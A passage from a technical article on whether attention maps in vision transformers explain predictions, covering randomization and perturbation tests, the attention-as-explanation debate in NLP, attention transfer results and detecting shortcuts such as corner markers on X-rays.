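| Pretrained model and each fine-tuned model | How far fine-tuning changed the map |

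The last row applies only to fine-tuning, and only to maps that don't need a classifier head.

Suppose maps from two networks trained on true labels have a rank correlation of 0.60. If the correlation between maps from a true-label network and a scrambled-label network is 0.55, the labels make little difference to the map. If it is 0.10, they make a large difference. But if maps from two true-label networks have a correlation of only 0.15, a value of 0.10 for scrambled labels looks like a clear pass but is almost no evidence that the labels affect the map.

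The control should be easier to interpret when the backbone is frozen and only a linear head is trained. With a standard loss and some weight decay, this training has a single best solution, so heads trained with different seeds should end up almost the same. Even a moderate drop in similarity would then suggest that scrambling the labels changed the explanations.

As in the parameter randomization test, the tester should explain the same class for every network. For the memorizing network, however, that class is an arbitrary collection of training images. Adding some training images to the test would help, because the memorizing network makes confident predictions on them.

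## What does a pass or a failure say about reading attention as explanation?

Someone who presents an attention map as an explanation may be making any of three claims. The weakest is that the map depends on what the network has learned. A stronger claim is that it shows where information flowed inside the network. The strongest is that it shows which patches the prediction relied on. Randomization checks test only the weakest claim.

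A toy network with two blocks and two patches, a bird and some sky, shows how one of these claims can hold while another fails. In block 1, the sky token attends only to the bird token and takes in its content, while the other tokens attend only to themselves. In block 2, the class token attends only to the sky token, and the classifier head uses only the content that came from the bird. Raw attention in the last block gives the sky 1 and the bird 0, and rollout gives each 0.25. But if the attention weights stay the same, covering the sky in the photograph doesn't change the class score, while covering the bird destroys it.

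Raw attention describes block 2 correctly, because the class token did get its information from the sky token, but it is a mistake to treat the sky in the photograph as the evidence. Both maps depend on learned weights, so both could pass a randomization check, and the check would not reveal this mistake.

### Different attention, same prediction

Language researchers debated whether attention explains predictions before the ViT existed. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) mainly tested recurrent networks that read a text in both directions and produce one vector per word. A single attention layer takes a weighted average of these vectors, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction. They reasoned that if attention explains predictions, the attention weights should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

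"Attention is not Explanation" tested whether attention weights agree with other measures of a word's importance, and whether changing the weights changes the prediction. Neither was consistently true. For the first test, the paper used Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, to compare attention with gradients and with the effect of leaving out one word at a time. On film reviews, the average τ was 0.37 for gradients and about 0.30 for leaving out words. On posts about baseball and hockey, both were below 0.15. On almost every dataset, gradients and leaving out words agreed with each other better than with attention.

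Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights and kept the rest of the network fixed. In one experiment, they shuffled each text's weights 100 times. In another, they searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing a text classifier's output by no more than 0.01. For one negative review, the original attention highlighted "waste" and the altered attention highlighted "was", but the output was 0.01 both times. Shuffling the weights changed that output by a median of only 0.006. They argue that since either heatmap could accompany the same prediction, nobody can conclude that the network made the prediction because it attended to "waste".

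Different attention weights can produce the same score. Suppose three word vectors would contribute 2, 2 and −1 to the score if each had all the attention. Weights of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 give a score of 1.4, and so do weights of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Such ties are more likely in a recurrent network because each word's vector also carries information about other words. On film reviews, the average τ between attention and gradients was 0.37 with a recurrent network and about 0.65 with a simpler network that processes each word separately.

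There were exceptions. When a network correctly identified diabetes from a patient's record, changing the attention often changed the prediction, probably because a few words were decisive. Jain and Wallace also acknowledge that gradients are not ground truth, and that a prediction may have several valid explanations, in which case they say the model should highlight all of them.

### The case for attention

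Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the correlation results but dispute the conclusion Jain and Wallace draw from the altered weights. A network computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace set the weights directly, separately for each text, without showing that any trained network would produce them.

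Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that "existence does not entail exclusivity", meaning that a second possible explanation doesn't make the original one false. A film review has 179 words on average, and a two-class classifier reduces them to one number, so more than one set of attention weights could probably produce that number.

"Attention is not not Explanation" proposes four stricter tests of whether attention explains a network's predictions. One retrains the network with equal attention on every word. On news articles, this lowered the F1 score only from 0.964 to 0.960, so the network hardly needed learned attention weights and the dataset couldn't settle the question. On diabetes records, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

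Another test compared eight networks trained with different random seeds to see how much attention normally varies. It varied a lot for patients without diabetes, so the altered weights are less remarkable.

The third test trains a complete second network, the adversary, to match the original's predictions while keeping its attention as different as possible. The fourth gives a network's attention weights to a much simpler network that processes each word separately. If the weights pick out useful words, they should help the simple network. The table shows the simple network's F1 scores.

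| Attention weights given to the simple network | Diabetes | Anemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Weights it learned itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Weights from the original network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Weights from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original network's attention was the best guide on three datasets and nearly tied for best on anemia. The adversary's attention was a worse guide than equal weights on both sets of film reviews.

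The adversaries' results also partly support Jain and Wallace. On long film reviews, one adversary's attention had almost no overlap with the original's, yet its F1 score was 0.888, against 0.902 for the original. On diabetes records, an equally large change in attention lowered the score from 0.775 to 0.643. How much the attention matters therefore depends on the task.

Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that researchers should be cautious about treating attention as the one faithful explanation, meaning an account of how the network actually reached its prediction, because adversarially chosen attention weights can yield nearly the same predictions. They think attention can still provide plausible explanations, which make sense to a person.

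The two positions are compatible. The test with the simple network shows that attention picks out words useful to another network, but not that the original network relied on them for a particular prediction.

### What carries over to images

Randomization checks randomize the learned weights and measure the effect on attention, while Jain and Wallace's experiment changed the attention and measured the effect on the prediction. A ViT's attention map could therefore change completely after randomization even if changing the attention hardly affects the model's predictions.

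In ViTs too, many different sets of attention weights give the same output, since each head in ViT-Base uses 197 weights per token to produce only 64 numbers. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection also applies, because the trained queries and keys may never produce those alternative weights.

Mixed information is also a problem in vision transformers. By the last block of a 12-block ViT, every patch token has been through 11 rounds of attention and may carry information from anywhere in the image. HiT, where patches never exchange information, is the closest counterpart to the language network that processes words separately.

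*LeGrad* reports that raw attention often highlights a few spots in the background instead of the object. On a test of locating named objects in varied photographs, raw attention from a ViT-B/16 scored 0.94 out of 100, rollout 8.75 and LeGrad's own method 48.38. Raw attention and rollout can't do well on this test because they give the same map for every object in a photograph. A bright spot in the background may still correctly show where the class token collects information, including information that came from the object, so it is not necessarily an error.

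*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) draws the same distinction for language models. It treats attention as a sign of where information is routed, which doesn't determine how the model uses it. The paper examined models that had been told not to use a particular word. In the cases where most failures occurred, the share of attention on the forbidden word was 0.012 when the model avoided it and 0.011 when the model used it.

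*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) describes a more direct test, which shifts 16–24% of a language model's attention and checks whether the model's behaviour changes in the predicted direction. A researcher could run a similar test on a ViT by stopping the class token from attending to one patch token in one block.

In the bird-and-sky network, blocking the class token's attention to the sky token would destroy the prediction, but covering the sky in the photograph would not. The results differ because blocking attention tests how information is routed between tokens, while covering patches tests which parts of the image the prediction relied on.

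### A new network with borrowed attention

In *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2024) ran what amounts to a large version of Wiegreffe and Pinter's test with the simple network. They started with a ViT-Large that had learned, without labels, to reconstruct missing patches of ImageNet photographs, then trained a new ViT-Large to classify the photographs.

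In attention copy, the new network uses the pretrained network's attention matrices in every block and learns everything else from scratch. In attention distillation, the new network computes its own attention but is trained to match the pretrained network's.

| How the new network was trained | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| From scratch, with its own attention | 83.0% |
| Attention copied from the pretrained network | 85.1% |
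| Attention distilled from the pretrained network | 85.7% |
| All pretrained weights fine-tuned | 85.7% |
| Attention copied from a random network | 72.7% |
| Attention distilled from a random network | 76.3% |

Copying the attention gave 78% of the improvement from fine-tuning all the weights. Copying attention from a random network did more than ten percentage points worse than training from scratch. This second test resembles Wiegreffe and Pinter's test with equal attention weights, because attention is nearly uniform in a ViT with a common small-weight initialization.

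When attention helps a new network classify photographs, that is better evidence that it contains learned information than a heatmap that changes after randomization. Noise can change a heatmap, but it wouldn't help a new network classify photographs.

The benefit of copying attention depends on the model and the data. With ViT-Base, the size that most explanation studies use, copying gave 82.0%, slightly less than the 82.5% from training from scratch. When Li and colleagues pretrained the ViT-Large on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, copying its attention gave 83.1% on ImageNet, barely better than training from scratch, while fine-tuning the same network gave 85.2%.

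The new network also receives far more than a heatmap. The researchers count about ten million attention values per image in a ViT-Large, whereas a raw attention map has 196. So the result doesn't show that averaging one row of the last block's attention over its heads preserves the useful part of those values.

Attention copy also shows why attention can't be the whole explanation. The old and new networks have the same attention matrices for every image, so their raw attention and rollout maps are identical, even though the old network reconstructs patches and the new one classifies objects. The new network's internal representations differed from the fine-tuned network's about as much as if it had been trained independently.

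Randomizing all of the new network's own weights would leave its attention maps unchanged too, because they come from the old network. A tester might record this as a failure, although the old network's attention is essential to the new network's accuracy. A failed check shows that the map doesn't depend on the weights the tester replaced, but the network may still need its attention.

### Removing the highlighted pixels

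Deletion tests are about what a prediction relied on. In the wafer study by Jia and colleagues, rollout on a ViT-Tiny had a deletion score of 0.211, while Grad-CAM on three other networks scored 0.432–0.525 (lower is better). The order stayed the same on the 140 wafers that all four networks classified correctly, so the ViT's lower accuracy doesn't explain its advantage.

But Grad-CAM was a weak method to compare against, because it did about as well as removing pixels in random order. In one training run on the two convolutional networks, Grad-CAM scored 0.486 on ResNet-18 and 0.544 on DenseNet-121, while random removal scored 0.498 and 0.508.

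The comparison within the ViT is more informative because the network stays the same. Random order scored 0.480, Grad-CAM 0.492, attention from the last block 0.367 and rollout 0.211. So both attention maps identified pixels the network needed, at least when the researchers replaced removed pixels with zeros.

Zero is the background value on a wafer map, so replacing a spot with zero completely removes the evidence of a defect there. Blurring instead fills the spot with a mixture of its neighbours. The next table compares the deletion scores from one training run of each network.

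| Network and method | Pixels set to zero | Pixels blurred |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, rollout | 0.221 | 0.693 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.700 |
| ResNet-18, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet-121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.681 |

With blurring, the two convolutional networks overtook the two transformers, and rollout dropped from first to third. ViT-Tiny still did better than Swin-Tiny, and ResNet-18 better than DenseNet-121, so the ranking was not fully reversed, although Jia and colleagues call it a reversal. They suggest that rollout dropped because it highlights small spots. If such a spot lies within a cluster of defects, blurring fills it in from the surrounding defects, and much of the evidence survives.

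The same researchers also tested photographs of industrial products, using pretrained networks and a single training run. Rollout had the worst deletion score, which measures how well a map shows what its network relied on (0.770, compared with 0.413 to 0.671 for Grad-CAM on the other networks). But its maps overlapped most with the marked defects (0.244, compared with 0.102 to 0.141). Judging the maps only by whether they highlight the defect would therefore favor rollout.

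Results also differ between transformers. In *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging*, Barekatain and Glocker (2025) compared Grad-CAM with a gradient-weighted form of rollout on four transformers and two datasets. They conclude that Grad-CAM is consistently better, but in their tables it has the better deletion score in only four of eight comparisons. On blood cells, rollout scored 0.42 and Grad-CAM 0.60 on a standard ViT, where lower is better. On a ViT pretrained without labels, rollout scored 0.36 and Grad-CAM 0.27.

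### Stable maps with little spatial precision

The August 2026 benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues tested 13 explanation methods and eight networks. Rollout gave the most stable maps on ViT-B/16. It scored 0.090 on a measure of how much a map changes after small changes to the image, compared with 0.186 for RISE, 1.939 for Grad-CAM and 2.692 for the plain gradient.

But its highest score landed on the object 64% of the time, hardly more often than a random point did (61%). The highest score landed on the object 93% of the time for Grad-CAM and 83% for AttnLRP. The rate for random points is so high because the boxes around the objects cover 59% of the image on average.

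Rollout's maps were also nearly flat. They scored 0.126 on a measure of concentration that is 0 when all scores are equal and close to 1 when a single point holds the entire total. Scores drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1 would give about 0.33. Rollout's stability is therefore weak evidence in its favor, because a map with few features has little that can change.

The benchmark doesn't settle whether rollout shows what the network relied on. One of its faithfulness measures correlates the scores of removed pixels with the resulting change in the prediction. Rollout averaged −0.023, but every method on every network scored between −0.072 and 0.085, and a statistical test found no significant difference between the methods. On a second measure, rollout scored −0.120 on ViT-B/16, the lowest of all 13 methods. The methods did not differ significantly on that measure after correction for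 multiple tests, but the test excluded rollout because rollout doesn't run on every network.

On wafers, by contrast, rollout highlighted small, distinct regions that the network depended on. That ViT was trained from scratch on simple patterns, with patches only four pixels wide. We therefore can't predict how rollout will behave on every ViT from how it behaves on ImageNet photographs. Method rankings transfer poorly between networks in general. In the benchmark, the methods' rankings for locating objects had an average correlation of only 0.35 between pairs of networks.

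### Combining randomization and perturbation tests

A tester could randomize all the weights and also run a perturbation test, which checks whether removing the highlighted patches lowers the class score more than removing randomly chosen ones.

If a map passes both tests, it depends on the network's learned weights, and the highlighted patches matter to the prediction, at least with the replacement the tester used. A user may treat those patches as information the network needed for its prediction. The map still doesn't show whether the colour, shape or texture of a patch mattered, or why the network scored one class above another. Attention rollout, for example, could pass both tests even though it produces the same map for every class.

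**The map passes randomization but fails perturbation.** It reflects something the network learned, but it is a poor guide to the evidence. Grad-CAM on the wafers is probably an example. On ResNet-18, it highlighted nearly the same area in the upper left for every wafer, and on DenseNet-121 it usually highlighted a lower corner. Because the position depended on the network, randomizing the weights would probably move it, and a tester would record a pass. Yet removing the highlighted pixels affected the network's output no more than removing random ones. The wafer results changed a lot when the removed pixels were replaced with a blur, so a tester should try another kind of replacement before rejecting a map for this reason.

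When a map fails randomization but passes perturbation, the highlighted patches matter, but the method would have highlighted them for a random network too. Suppose every photograph shows one large object in the middle. A fixed bright spot in the centre would cover part of the object, and removing that part would lower almost any good classifier's score. The area did matter in these photographs, but the spot's position doesn't depend on the network, so the map would miss evidence in a corner.

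**If the map fails both tests**, neither test supports using it to explain the prediction. But a map can fail the perturbation test even when it highlights relevant evidence, if that evidence is redundant. For example, if a photograph shows two birds and either is enough for the prediction, covering one at a time has no effect. Covering both would show that the network needs at least one of them.

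### Finding a shortcut and showing where a backbone attends

What these results mean in practice depends on the task. A hospital may want to know whether its classifier recognizes pneumonia by a marker in the corner of the X-ray, while a researcher may only want to know where a pretrained backbone attends.

| Randomization | Perturbation | Finding a shortcut | Showing where a backbone attends |
|---|---|---|---|
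| Pass | Pass | The highlights are good leads if the map also depends on the classifier head | Training shaped the pattern, and the patches also matter to the prediction |
| Pass | Fail | The highlights are weak leads | Training shaped the pattern, which may show routing without showing the evidence |
| Fail | Pass | The map may miss a shortcut in an unusual place | Raw attention is still accurate, but training may not have caused the pattern |
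| Fail | Fail | The map is no help | Raw attention is still accurate, but reveals little about training or the evidence |

Raw attention and rollout are poor choices for the hospital even if they pass both tests, because neither depends on the classifier head. The head may determine whether the prediction relies on the lungs or the marker.

The usual similarity scores can also fail to reveal a shortcut. Suppose two networks' maps rank 196 patches in the same order, except that the marker's patch, the only one that matters here, is first in one map and last in the other. The maps still have a rank correlation of 0.97 and a top-10% overlap of 0.95, so they look almost identical by either score.

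A better test adds a shortcut to the training data. The tester adds a marker to the pneumonia images in one training set and to random images in another, then trains a network on each. A useful explanation method should rank the marker's patch high only for the network that learned to rely on it.

To check the hospital's own classifier, the tester can then cover the marker. If this lowers the probability of pneumonia from 0.92 to 0.35, but covering the lungs lowers it only to 0.88, the classifier relies heavily on the marker. The tester can use the map to choose what to cover, but the evidence comes from how the probability changes.

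The researcher studying the backbone needs much less from the map. Raw attention is a direct readout of the attention weights, so it is accurate even for a random network. A randomization check helps show whether training produced the pattern. If a bright centre remains after every weight has been randomized, the researcher shouldn't credit pretraining with it. The map is the same for every class, which is fine because the researcher isn't asking about a particular class.

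Averaging over heads can still mislead. If one head gives two patches weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the average is 0.5 for both, although neither head weights them equally. Showing the heads separately avoids this. Rollout needs more caution because it only estimates the flow of information through the blocks.
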